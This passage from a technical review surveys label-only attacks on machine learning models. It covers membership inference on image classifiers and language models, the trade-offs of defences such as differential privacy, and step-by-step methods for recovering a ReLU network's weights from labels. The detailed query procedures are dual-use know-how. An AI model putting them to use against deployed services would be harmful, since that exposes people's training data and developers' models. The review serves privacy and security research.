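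Their own attack, YOQO, compares surrogate models trained with a record to surrogates trained without it. The attacker trains 16 surrogates on its own data, then adds the record to each of the 16 training sets and trains 16 more. Training on a record pushes the decision boundary slightly away from it, which leaves a thin region of inputs that the second group labels correctly and the first group doesn't. The attacker looks for an input in that region by altering the record step by step until the surrogates trained with the record give the correct label and the others give the most plausible wrong one. It sends only this input to the target model, and a correct label indicates that the record was in the training set.

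On CIFAR-10, against a model trained on 2,500 photographs, YOQO was right about 82 per cent of the time. The boundary attack was right about 81 per cent of the time with more than 20,000 queries per record, and the gap attack 68 per cent. But YOQO requires the attacker to train 16 new models for each record it checks. A version that needs less computation leaves out the surrogates trained on the record and instead keeps the altered input close to the original. It was right 79 per cent of the time.

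*OSLO* describes another one-query attack, which also avoids training on the record. Against a CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 training photographs, the attacker trains 12 surrogates on 25,000 photographs of its own, using six architectures that all differ from the target's. It then prepares each query as follows:

1. Using three of the surrogates, the attacker works out which small changes to the pixels most reduce confidence in the correct label.
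2. It applies these changes to the photograph with gradually increasing strength.
3. It monitors the other nine surrogates and stops as soon as their confidence in the correct label drops below a chosen threshold, such as 1 per cent.
4. It sends the altered photograph to the target.

The photograph now has just enough distortion to make a model that was not trained on the original misclassify it. If the target misclassifies it too, as the surrogates did, the attacker has no evidence of membership. If the target classifies it correctly, the attacker declares the original a member.

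The attacker can adjust the threshold to flag fewer non-members, but then also catches fewer members. Stopping at the first wrong label caught 61 per cent of members and flagged 31 per cent of non-members. A threshold of 1 per cent confidence caught 7.8 per cent of members and flagged 0.9 per cent of non-members, and a threshold of 0.1 per cent caught 5.0 per cent and flagged 0.2 per cent. YOQO has no comparable setting.

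*OSLO* compares attacks by *precision*, the share of flagged records that really are members. On CIFAR-10 its attack reached 96.2 per cent with one query. Two boundary attacks reached 64.5 and 71.4 per cent with about 6,000 queries per record. The noise attack reached 61.3 per cent with about 700, and the augmentation attack reached 69.2 per cent with about ten. Each figure is the attack's highest precision while finding more than 1 per cent of members. At 96.2 per cent precision, the *OSLO* attack found 5 per cent of members, which means about 50 correct detections and two false alarms in a test of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

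### What the surrogates contribute

One query can replace 6,000 because most of the 6,000 measured something the attacker could have learned without querying the target. A record's distance from the decision boundary depends mainly on how easy the record is for any model of that kind, and only partly on whether the target trained on it. The attacker can use surrogate models to estimate how easy the record is, then query the target only for evidence that it trained on the record.

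The attack therefore depends on surrogates that resemble the target. In one test in *OSLO*, the target was trained on deliberately distorted images, which made it harder to fool, but the surrogates were not. The attack flagged 95.6 per cent of members and 52.7 per cent of non-members, which made it nearly useless. When the attacker trained the surrogates the same way as the target, the figures returned to 15.7 and 0.7 per cent. Smaller mismatches did little harm. Precision stayed above 95 per cent when the surrogates used a different training algorithm.

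The attacker also needs data like the target's. An outsider may struggle to get records like a hospital's, but a rival AI developer probably has both similar data and the computers to train surrogates. If the rival could have an inspector run a prepared input through the target model and report whether the output was correct, it might need only one verdict per record.

Li and colleagues developed an attack that uses a few more queries and gives the attacker finer control. It blends each photograph with a plain white image in about 30 equal steps and counts the steps until the target's label changes. The attacker makes the same count on 256 surrogates that never saw the photograph, fits a bell curve to the results, and checks where the target's count falls on it. A count far above the typical one suggests that the photograph was in the target's training set. The attack takes 5 to 50 queries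 per record. The attacker also makes 20,000 one-off queries to have the target label the surrogates' training data, although leaving this step out weakened the attack only slightly.

Each attack was scored by the share of members it found while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of non-members. Random guessing would find 0.1 per cent of members. Against three CIFAR-10 models, the new attack found between 1.6 and 2.9 per cent. The noise attack, the boundary attack and YOQO each found less than 0.2 per cent, although YOQO had matched the boundary attack on average accuracy. None of the older attacks tested exceeded 0.34 per cent. The comparison did not include the attack from *OSLO*, which found 6.7 per cent of members at the same false positive rate on CIFAR-100. That result is hard to compare with these because the target was of a more overfitted kind.

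Counting queries per record can also understate the risk. *LoMime* (2026) uses labels to build a single copy of the target, then runs all its membership tests on the copy. Building the copy took about as many queries as earlier label-only attacks would need to check 1 per cent of the training records. After that, the attacker could check any number of records without querying the target again. On shopping, location and hospital data, tests on the copy came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of attacks on the original model.

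*Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents the first label-only attack on models that classify whole graphs (networks of points and links). *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) infers membership from a device's power consumption and uses the blending attack as the benchmark for what labels alone reveal.

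### How often a positive result is right

In most of these experiments half of the records are members. An attacker searching for members in the real world may face much longer odds. If a share π of the records it checks are members, the share of its positive results that are right is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With a TPR of 10 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, 99 per cent of positive results are right when half the records are members, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the attacker checks a million records, of which 1,000 are members. The attack finds 100 of the members and wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 records, so only 100 of its 1,099 positive results, or 9 per cent, are right.

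The table applies the formula to results from the experiments. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and target | TPR | FPR | Positives right, half members | Positives right, 1 member in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75.6 | 57 | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues, MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 97 | 2.8 |
| *OSLO*, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 96 | 2.4 |
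| *OSLO*, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 99 | 6.3 |

A rise from 0.1 to 6.3 per cent is large and could be enough to decide which records to investigate further, but it would not prove that a developer had used a particular file. For half of its positive results to be right at the same starting odds, an attack with a TPR of 10 per cent would need an FPR of 0.01 per cent, or one false alarm in 10,000 non-members. A test with 1,000 non-members, like the one in *OSLO*, cannot measure a rate that low, and even its figures for an FPR of 0.1 per cent depend on a single false alarm.

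Researchers have partly adjusted to this problem. According to *LeakBoost* (2026), recent work conventionally reports the true positive rate at low false positive rates. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents an addition to existing attacks that guarantees a limit on the expected share of false alarms among positive results.

Even odds that a record was in the training set are sometimes realistic. Choquette-Choo and colleagues imagine an attacker that knows a patient took part in one of two medical studies and can query the model from each. A publisher that suspects a developer of copying its archive may also start out fairly confident, so a modest attack could be enough to decide whether the copying happened.

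The attack's success also depends heavily on the target model. Most of these models had small training sets and overfitted heavily, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge, and none was a language model. When Li and colleagues enlarged a model's training set from 10,000 to 30,000 photographs, the gap between its training and test accuracy fell from 32 to 17 percentage points. The share of members that their attack found at an FPR of 0.1 per cent fell from 4.0 to about 1.0 per cent. At the same FPR, it found 0.16 and 0.68 per cent of members in two traffic-sign models with gaps of only seven and eight points.

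A large training set doesn't protect a model that still overfits. When Wu and colleagues attacked a model trained on 75,000 photographs, YOQO inferred membership correctly 81 per cent of the time. The gap attack alone reached 76 per cent, which implies a gap of about 51 points between training and test accuracy.

Some records are also much more exposed than average. Choquette-Choo and colleagues targeted unusual records, those with few similar ones in the data, and found that this always improved the attack's precision on models without effective defences. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) concentrates on records near the decision boundary, because any competent model is confident about easy records, so confidence about a borderline one is more likely to come from memorisation. That attack uses scores, and how well it would work with labels instead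 remains an open question.

### Changing how the model trains

Disguising scores does not change the labels, so an effective defence has to change what the model learns. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 photographs. Most failed to keep even the gap attack's accuracy below 60 per cent. Only strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training consistently reduced the leak. L2 regularisation penalises large weights during training, which discourages the model from fitting quirks in the data. Differentially private training limits how far any one record can move the weights at each step and adds random noise. Both made the models markedly less accurate on new photographs.

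Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off. Quadrupling the L2 penalty reduced YOQO's accuracy from 72 to 58 per cent and the boundary attack's from 72 to 56 per cent, but it also made training unstable and lowered the target model's accuracy.

Li and colleagues measured how differentially private training affected their VGG-16 model. A smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. The last column gives the share of members that their attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, where random guessing would find 0.1 per cent.

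| Training method | ε | Model's accuracy on new photographs (%) | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 75.6 | 1.56 |
| Limit on each record's influence, no noise | none | 57.5 | 0.83 |
| Limit and light noise | 1,523 | 58.1 | 0.20 |
| Limit and moderate noise | 43 | 48.2 | 0.09 |
| Limit and heavy noise | 6 | 37.7 | 0.12 |

An ε of 1,523 guarantees nothing in practice, yet it brought the attack most of the way down to random guessing. Light noise may therefore be worth adding against known attacks, but a better attack could undo the benefit because the formal guarantee is too weak to rule it out. An ε of 6 halved the model's accuracy, and even that guarantee is loose. Choquette-Choo and colleagues likewise found that private training matched an undefended model's accuracy only when ε was above 100, a guarantee they call mostly meaningless.

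Reducing overfitting can also make membership easier to infer. Training models on copies of each photograph shifted by up to five pixels raised accuracy on new photographs from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent and narrowed the gap between accuracy on training photographs and on new ones. The boundary attack and the attack that uses scores became weaker, but the augmentation attack became stronger because the model had learned to recognise the same shifted copies that the attacker was sending. A developer who tested the model with only the first two attacks would have wrongly concluded that the training data had become safer.

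The best compromise they found was to pre-train a network on other data, in this case CIFAR-100, and then adapt it to CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last layer, the attacker could do no better than the gap attack, since a single layer has little capacity to memorise. Combining pre-training with differentially private training reduced the leak and lowered accuracy only slightly. This approach protects only the records used for the adaptation, so it would not help a developer whose confidential records are in the pre-training data.

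## Experiments that recover a network's weights from labels

Membership attacks use surrogate models to make measurements. Some attackers want the copy itself, and they can aim either to imitate the target's behavior or to recover its weights.

### Imitation and recovery

An attacker can imitate a target model by querying it and training a surrogate on the labels it returns. Tramèr and colleagues copied several kinds of model in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). In each round of one label-only method, they trained a surrogate on the labels collected so far, then queried the target on inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary to get labels for the next round. Labels far from the boundary are predictable, so they add little information.

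In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), Jagielski and colleagues distinguished accurate copies of a model, which give correct answers, from faithful copies, which give the target's answers, including its mistakes. Training on labels is unlikely to produce a perfectly faithful copy because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Even two models trained on the same data will disagree about some inputs.

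An attacker can train a surrogate to imitate almost any kind of model without knowing how the target is built, but the surrogate's weights needn't resemble the target's. To recover the real weights, the attacker has to treat each label as a measurement and calculate the weights from these measurements.

Cryptographers have done most of this work, because a neural network resembles a block cipher, a standard method of encryption. Both alternate linear steps that use secret numbers with simple nonlinear steps that are publicly known. Code-breakers have long recovered secret keys by choosing inputs to a cipher and studying the outputs, and the same approach can recover a network's weights.

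### A worked example with two inputs

The attacks described here work on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is *active* when its input is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the whole network is linear and its decision boundary is flat. When a neuron switches, the boundary usually bends, and the attacker can find these bends using labels alone.

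Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and three neurons:

- A = ReLU(x)
- B = ReLU(y)
- C = ReLU(1 − x − y)

The network outputs "positive" if A + B + 2C is more than 4, and "negative" otherwise. The attacker knows there are three neurons in one layer but does not know any of the numbers.

The search starts with one input from each class, say (0, 0), which is negative, and (10, 10), which is positive. A binary search along the line between them locates the point where the label changes, (2, 2), to within 0.00002 after twenty queries. A second search, between (0, 0) and (10, 6), ends at (2.5, 1.5).

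Because the boundary is flat nearby, the attacker can extend the line through these two points and predict that the boundary also passes through (3, 1), (3.5, 0.5) and (4, 0). Queries on either side of each point confirm this. The next prediction, (4.5, −0.5), fails because every input close to it is positive. The attacker searches again and finds that the boundary now runs straight down along x = 4, so it must have bent at (4, 0), where some neuron switched. The attacker then follows the boundary all the way round and finds five more bends, at (0, 4), (−3, 4), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (4, −3).

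Each neuron switches along a straight line, and each line crosses this boundary twice, so the six bends form three pairs. With only two inputs, any two bends lie on some line, so the attacker may have to try all 15 ways of pairing them and check which one produces a copy with the right labels. More inputs make the grouping much easier. In a network with 784 inputs, each bend is a flat piece of 782 dimensions, and two pieces from different neurons almost never fit into one flat surface of 783 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues compare this to lines in ordinary space, where two lines chosen at random hardly ever lie in the same plane.

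The right pairing gives three lines. The bends at (0, 4) and (0, −1) lie on x = 0, those at (4, 0) and (−1, 0) on y = 0, and those at (−3, 4) and (4, −3) on x + y = 1. Each line determines a neuron's weights up to a scale and a sign. For instance, the line x = 0 could belong to ReLU(x) or to ReLU(−x). Of the two, a working copy needs only the sign, which determines the side of the line where the neuron is active.

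Three neurons have eight possible combinations of signs, and here only one fits. Suppose the attacker had B and C right but made A active for negative x. B would then be the only active neuron between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the boundary there would be horizontal, but it actually slopes at 45 degrees.

That slope also shows that A and B count equally in the output. Between (−3, 4) and (−1, 0), where B and C are active, the slope shows that C counts twice as much as B. Any point on the boundary then gives the threshold. At (4, 0), A is 4 and the other two neurons are zero, so the threshold is 4. The attacker now has the whole network except for its scale.

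The attacker recovers a deeper network one layer at a time. Seen from the inputs, a second-layer neuron switches along a bent line, because the first-layer neurons bend it. But once the attacker has recovered the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs at each bend it has found. The second layer's lines are straight in terms of those outputs, so the attacker can group the bends, solve for the weights and fix the signs as before. It then moves on to the third layer.

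The example also shows why high agreement on labels is weak evidence that an attacker has the weights. Suppose a surrogate's boundary is off by 0.1 all the way round. The boundary is about 22 units long, so the surrogate mislabels a strip of area about 2.2. If the test inputs are spread evenly over a 20-by-20 square, the surrogate still agrees with the target on more than 99 per cent of them.

### The problem of the signs

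In their 2024 attack, Chen and colleagues tried every combination of signs because they could find no better way. This is easy with three neurons, but a single layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations, far more than any computer could try. According to Carlini and colleagues, the largest networks Chen's team attacked had four neurons in two hidden layers, the layers between the inputs and the output. The method was also limited to two classes.

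Carlini and colleagues replaced the search with a measurement. The attacker starts at a bend in the decision boundary caused by the target neuron, walks along the boundary in both directions, and records how far it gets before the boundary bends again. On the active side, the target neuron passes its changes on to later layers, so the neurons there change faster and tend to switch sooner. On the inactive side, it outputs zero and contributes nothing to those changes. The side with the shorter walk is therefore more likely to be active. Bends caused by neurons in the same or an earlier layer don't help identify the active side, so the attacker has to recognise them and either walk past them or discard the starting point.

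A single comparison is often wrong. In their test network, later neurons changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side on average. For the hardest neuron they checked, the active side was the faster one at only 59 per cent of bends. The attacker therefore takes a vote over many bends. If the winning side gets a share of 1/2 + δ of the votes, then the number of votes needed to keep the chance of error below α is

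N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²).

Reaching 99 per cent confidence takes about 100 votes when the share is 65 per cent and over 900 when it is 55 per cent. The number of votes needed grows only moderately as the networks get larger, so the attack no longer needs an exponential search. The paper presents this as the first label-only attack whose queries and running time are both *polynomial*, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

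Its main test was on a network with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters (the weights and the constants that neurons add to their inputs). The network had been trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs but got only 52 per cent of the test images right. The attack recovered each neuron's weights up to sign, usually to 18 or more binary digits, in about 16 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Finding the signs took another 8.5 hours. Thirteen neurons needed a second run with new bends, after which all 832 signs were correct.

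However, the researchers did not do this from labels alone. To save time, they calculated the direction of the decision boundary from the network's own weights, whereas a real attacker would have to measure it with queries. They attacked each layer on the assumption that the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly. They also excluded the time for grouping the bends from the total, because comparing about a million bends pair by pair would have taken weeks. For the sign test, they started from known switching points of each neuron, and Ito and colleagues report that the test then detected later switches by looking inside the network. The experiment shows that each step works if the previous one succeeded, but it doesn't establish how many queries the whole attack would need. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and leave a complete attack to future work.

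They have since added a complete attack that uses only labels, but its target is an untrained, artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues explain that this target is unusually easy because its designers made the weight vectors within each layer perpendicular to each other and adjusted the neurons so that each was active for about half of the inputs. An attacker can then often find bends, rare in trained networks, at which every neuron in the earlier layers is active. From such a bend, a walk on the inactive side cannot make any later neuron switch until an earlier one does, so a single walk may be enough to determine the sign.

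### Neurons that almost never switch

The method depends on seeing each neuron switch between active and inactive. Ito, Miura and Todo tested whether that is realistic in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025; presented at CRYPTO 2026). They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons per layer, on handwritten digits (94.7 per cent accuracy) and pictures of clothing (84.8 per cent). They then fed the networks random inputs and counted how often each neuron was active.

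In deeper layers, the most one-sided neurons became exponentially less likely to switch. This makes them harder to find, because the researchers also found that a neuron's number of bends was roughly proportional to how often it switched. An attacker who tries a billion random inputs will probably miss a neuron that switches less than once in a billion. Some neurons can never switch. For example, a neuron beyond the first layer receives only numbers that are zero or positive, so if its weights and its constant are all positive, it is always active.

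A neuron that is always inactive doesn't harm the attack, because it outputs zero and a copy of the network without it behaves the same. A *persistent* neuron, one that is always or almost always active, is a serious problem because it sends a changing value to the next layer. An attacker who doesn't know about this value will misinterpret every bend in that layer.

Ito and colleagues measured the damage by leaving a single persistent neuron in the ninth layer unrecovered and trying to recover the tenth. Extra bends reduced the error in the recovered weights at first, but the error levelled off well above zero. They also proved an upper bound on the error, and the measured errors followed it closely. The error was smaller in wider networks, falling slightly faster than in inverse proportion to the width, but an attacker cannot choose its target's width. In a deep network, the errors from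 one layer carry over to the next.

The paper therefore concludes that the attack by Carlini and colleagues is not always polynomial. The number of queries needed before a persistent neuron switches can grow exponentially with depth, and if the neuron never switches, no number of queries is enough.

The proposed remedy makes use of the fact that a neuron that is always active might as well not have a ReLU. It simply multiplies and adds, and so its effect merges with that of the next layer. Let g be the outputs of the layer before the persistent neuron, w its weights and b its constant. Let h be the outputs of the other neurons in its own layer. A neuron in the next layer, with weights u for h, weight v for the persistent neuron and constant c, switches where

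u·h + v(w·g + b) + c = 0.

This describes a flat surface if the attacker treats h and g as one long list of inputs. The attacker can therefore use the next layer's bends, which are easier to find, to solve for u and for the product of v and w. The resulting copy gives the same labels as the original except on the very rare inputs that switch the persistent neuron off, which the attacker would have been very unlikely to find.

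### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported what they believe is the first complete attack on trained networks of this type that uses nothing but labels. It depends on a new way to find the signs. The attacker already knows the direction of the decision boundary on each side of a bend, since it needed both directions to locate the bend precisely. Write each direction as the list of numbers perpendicular to the boundary, called the *normal*. If only the target neuron switches at the bend, then

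normal on the active side = normal on the inactive side + β × (the target neuron's weights),

for some number β. (For a neuron in a deeper layer, the attacker first translates its weights into the terms of the network's inputs.) The normal on the active side therefore tends to line up more strongly, in one direction or the other, with the neuron's weights. The attacker measures this with the cosine of the angle between them, squares it because β can be positive or negative, and adds up the differences between the two sides over many bends.

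In the network with two inputs, neuron A has the weights (1, 0). At the bend (0, 4), the normal is (1, 1) on the right and (0, 1) on the left, so the squared cosines are 0.5 and 0. This correctly suggests that A is active on the right. At the bend (0, −1), the squared cosines are 0.2 on the right and 0.5 on the left, which wrongly suggests that A is active on the left. The sum over both bends still favours the right, but two bends are too few to rely on. Ito and colleagues calculate that about 45 should usually be enough.

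The attack also needs a correction for trained networks, whose neurons often have similar weights, so a normal can line up with the target neuron by accident. The correction reduces the influence of directions that many other neurons in the layer share. In a test on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, with 50 bends per neuron, the corrected method got 506 of 510 signs right. The walking method of Carlini and colleagues got 337 right from the same bends. Both methods were given exact data, so the test compares them only under ideal conditions. The new method also needs no further queries, while the walking method needs many for every walk.

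In deeper layers, bends caused by a neuron in a later layer can look as if they share a neuron in the layer under attack, so the attacker recovers a neuron that doesn't exist. To detect these false neurons, the attacker predicts a new place where the supposed neuron's surface should meet the decision boundary, then checks whether the boundary bends there. Individual weights can also be missing, because the attacker can't recover the weight between an earlier neuron and the target neuron if the earlier one is inactive at every bend found for the target. The attacker then searches for a bend where the earlier neuron is active. If that fails, it works out the missing weight from the next layer's bends, much as it would for a persistent neuron.

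Ito and colleagues attacked four networks, each with 784 inputs, ten classes and hidden layers of 16 neurons. Two classified handwritten digits and two classified clothing.

| Target | Hidden layers | Neurons recovered | Queries | Same label as the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 74 of 74 | 2^32.3 | 98.5 |
| Digits | 6 | 103 of 106 | 2^36.6 | 99.9 |
| Clothing | 4 | 74 of 74 | 2^32.3 | 100.0 |
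| Clothing | 6 | 105 of 106 | 2^36.6 | 99.7 |

The neuron counts include the ten outputs. The four neurons the attack missed were active for at most 1 per cent of random inputs.

The agreement in the last column was measured on 100,000 inputs of random noise drawn from a bell curve, not on pictures of digits or clothing. A neuron that hardly ever responds to noise might respond to real pictures, so the agreement on those could be lower. The recovered weights are better evidence that the attack succeeded. With each hidden neuron's list of weights scaled to length 1, every recovered list was within 0.00001 of the true one. Strangely, the lowest agreement came from a network in which the attack had recovered every neuron. The researchers suggest that numerical errors and missing neurons may cause disagreement. Of these, only numerical errors can apply to that network.

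These targets are also shallower than the 20-layer networks in which persistent neurons caused problems. The researchers found no persistent neurons in any of the four, so these experiments did not test the remedy for them.

### What the attack costs

The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters, with 12,560 in the first hidden layer, 816 in the other three hidden layers and 170 in the output layer. The attack on the digit classifier of this size used about 5.3 billion queries, or about 390,000 per parameter. That would take about 170 years at one query a second and an hour and a half at a million a second. The faster rate is realistic only for someone who runs the model on their own hardware, for example inside a device that hides the weights.

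The attacker uses almost all of the queries to collect bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. The attacker must measure the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend, and each measurement needs a separate search for nearly every one of the 784 inputs. The calculations that follow take little computing time. For the smaller digit classifier, solving for the weights and signs took about two minutes.

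Deeper networks take more queries to attack. The networks with six hidden layers have only 4 per cent more parameters than those with four, but attacking them took 20 times as many queries, because the researchers collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. Networks with more inputs also take more queries. If the number of queries per bend rises in proportion to the number of inputs, collecting a million bends from the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues used would take about a trillion queries. This rough extrapolation gives an idea of how many queries their shortcuts saved.

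The number of labels the attack used reflects its method more than how much labels can reveal. Specifying 13,546 numbers to 17 binary digits each takes about 230,000 bits. One label out of ten carries up to 3.3 bits, so by the counting bound 70,000 labels might in principle be enough. The attack used more than 75,000 times that number. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers, by contrast, comes close to its bound. A more efficient way to collect bends could therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed, and Ito and colleagues name this as the main task for future work.

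If an inspector answered questions about individual weights, a recipient would not need this geometry. The recipient could ask for each binary digit in turn and recover a network of this size, to the same precision, after 230,000 verdicts.

### What the attacks take for granted

The table shows how far each attack has got. "Inside access" means the researchers used knowledge of the weights that a real attacker would not have.

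| Attack | Largest target | Trained on real data? | Inside access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 hidden neurons | yes | no |
| Carlini and colleagues, original | 832 hidden neurons | yes | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, updated | 96 hidden neurons | no | no |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 96 hidden neurons | yes | no |

The attacks by Carlini and colleagues and those in both papers by Ito and colleagues also share four assumptions about the target and the attacker's access to it.

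The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. A developer may well keep this secret, but an inspector's verdicts could easily reveal it, since binary search can find the number of layers from answers to threshold questions like "Does the model have more than 50 layers?"

The attacker can also send any numbers as input. The attacks use values such as −1.3 and adjust them in tiny steps, whereas an image file normally stores each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would prevent the attacker from sending such values or making such small adjustments. The attacker would then have much the same difficulty as with the words in a spam filter.

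The target has to calculate with high precision. Carlini and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their experiments, but companies often run their models at 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. Rounding makes the boundary slightly jagged, and the attacker may mistake the jagged edges for bends. Ito and colleagues found that even when the target doesn't round, small errors in one layer build up in the next.

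Finally, the target must be a fully connected ReLU network, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. It must also have been trained in the ordinary way. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately construct a network on which their attack fails.

The 2026 work keeps all four of these assumptions but relaxes two others that earlier work relied on: that every neuron switches often enough to be seen, and that the attacker can measure the boundary's direction without error.

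### What is missing for transformers

Large language models are transformers, which do not satisfy the last assumption at all. The attack works by finding the sharp bends where the flat pieces of a ReLU network meet. A transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each word influences the others, multiplies together values computed from the input and passes the results through an exponential function. Other steps divide a layer's values by their overall size, and most recent models have replaced ReLU with a smooth curve. The decision boundaries are therefore curved, and a neuron's change of state leaves no corner for the attacker to find. Nobody has shown how to adapt the method to such boundaries.

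A further obstacle with language models is that their input is text, which the model divides into *tokens* (words or parts of words from a fixed list). There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attacker cannot bisect the line between two prompts. The output can carry more information than an image classifier's, up to 17 bits, because the next token comes from a list of perhaps 100,000. But services often choose that token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels.

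Even if someone solved these problems, the size of large models would still be an obstacle. At 390,000 queries per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 1.6 × 10^17 queries, or 5,000 years at a million queries a second. The number of queries would probably rise faster than the number of parameters, as it did when the digit classifier gained two layers. An attack that recovered weights from a commercial language model used a different method and obtained only the final layer.

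Modern image classifiers also differ from the networks in these experiments. The network from which Carlini and colleagues recovered 935,370 parameters classified about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the best model they cite, a transformer, classified 99.5 per cent correctly. Imitating a model avoids these obstacles, because training a surrogate requires only inputs, labels and computing power, whatever the target's design.

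## What has been learned from deployed language models

Several groups have queried commercial language models to try to find out whether particular texts were in the training data. Another group measured the width of some of OpenAI's models through queries and recovered the weights of their last layer. Nobody can yet recover a large language model's weights from labels.

### How much a reply can carry

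In research on image classifiers, a "label-only" attacker sees one class per query, but in research on language models the term usually means that the attacker sees generated text. He, Li and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Zhu and Yang (2026) do too in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, and they call this the most restrictive setting.

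Text can carry far more information than a class label. A reply of 30 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 500 bits, while a pass/fail verdict carries at most one. An attack that works on text may therefore fail against an inspector that answers only "pass" or "fail". Some attacks use only one bit of each reply, so their results are a better guide to what verdicts could reveal.

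### Estimating a text's probability from single words

He and colleagues first tried altering the input and checking whether the output changed, a method that works on image classifiers. They swapped neighbouring words, replaced words, or translated the text into another language and back, but none of these changes helped. They scored each attack by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Against Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the three versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

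He et al. suggest two reasons why label-only membership inference works less well on language models than on small image classifiers. Developers train a language model on most of its texts only once or a few times, so it overfits much less. Changing a single token can also change the model's next word whether or not it trained on the text, so such changes are too coarse to detect a small difference between texts it trained on and texts it didn't.

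Their own attack, PETAL, estimates how probable the model finds a text, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they trained on. The usual measure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity suggests membership. An attacker that sees only text has to estimate the probabilities, which PETAL does as follows:

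1. The attacker gives the model the beginning of the text and records the next token it generates. It repeats this for every position in the text.
2. A separate program scores how similar in meaning each generated token is to the real one.
3. The attacker converts these scores into log-probabilities, using a straight line fitted to GPT-2 XL, an older open model whose probabilities anyone can calculate.
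4. It computes the perplexity from the estimates.

Suppose the text reads "The ship reached port on Monday". If the model continues "The ship reached" with "harbour", it probably gave "port" a fairly high probability too, but if it continues with "forty", it probably did not. The attacker then supplies the real word "port" before asking for the next word, so that one wrong guess does not affect later guesses.

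On a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, similarity and log-probability had an average correlation of 0.77, and the fitted lines had similar slopes for four quite different models, which explains why an attacker can use a surrogate in place of the target. With one query per token on texts of 32 words, PETAL reached an AUC of 0.64 on Pythia-6.9B, the same as an attack that used the true probabilities. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, PETAL found 4.9 per cent of members and the other attack found 6.2 per cent. Hiding the probabilities therefore protected the training data very little, though neither attack was strong.

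### Sampling many continuations

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, ask for longer continuations and look for copied phrases. The attacker gives the model the first half of a text and has it generate 50 or 100 continuations. The attacker then calculates the *coverage* of each one, which is the share of words in the real second half that belong to sufficiently long runs also found in the continuation. Suppose the real second half is "the ship left the harbour before dawn on Monday" and the model writes "the ship left the harbour at night". The two share a run of five words, so with a minimum run of three words, the coverage is 5/9, or 56 per cent. High coverage suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

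On extracts from books, coverage gave an AUC of 0.91 against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 0.84 against two other versions of GPT-3.5. The presumed members were extracts from famous literature, and the non-members came from books published after 2023. The fame of the literature may have raised these scores, since a model can learn a well-known passage from quotations without training on the book.

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents SimMIA, an attack that again uses single words but samples each one repeatedly. For every position in the text, the attacker asks the model for the next word 10 or 100 times and averages the samples' similarity to the real word. The attacker then puts several texts that the model did not train on in front of the text and repeats the process. These added texts tend to disrupt predictions more for members than for non-members, so the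 attacker compares the two averages. A simpler version counts only exact matches.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turn the samples into an estimate of the word's probability. An exact match counts as 1, and other words count for less the further their meaning is from the real word. In the tests on commercial models, a similarity of 0.9 counted as 0.37 and a similarity of 0.5 as less than 0.01. The attacker averages the logarithms of these estimates over the text in three conditions: with nothing in front, with known or presumed non-members in front, and with known or presumed members in front. The membership score is

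(average after non-members − average after members) / average with nothing in front.

All three averages are negative. If they are −2.6, −1.8 and −2.0 respectively, the score is 0.4. If the added texts make almost no difference, say −2.0, −1.9 and −2.0, the score is 0.05, which suggests a non-member.

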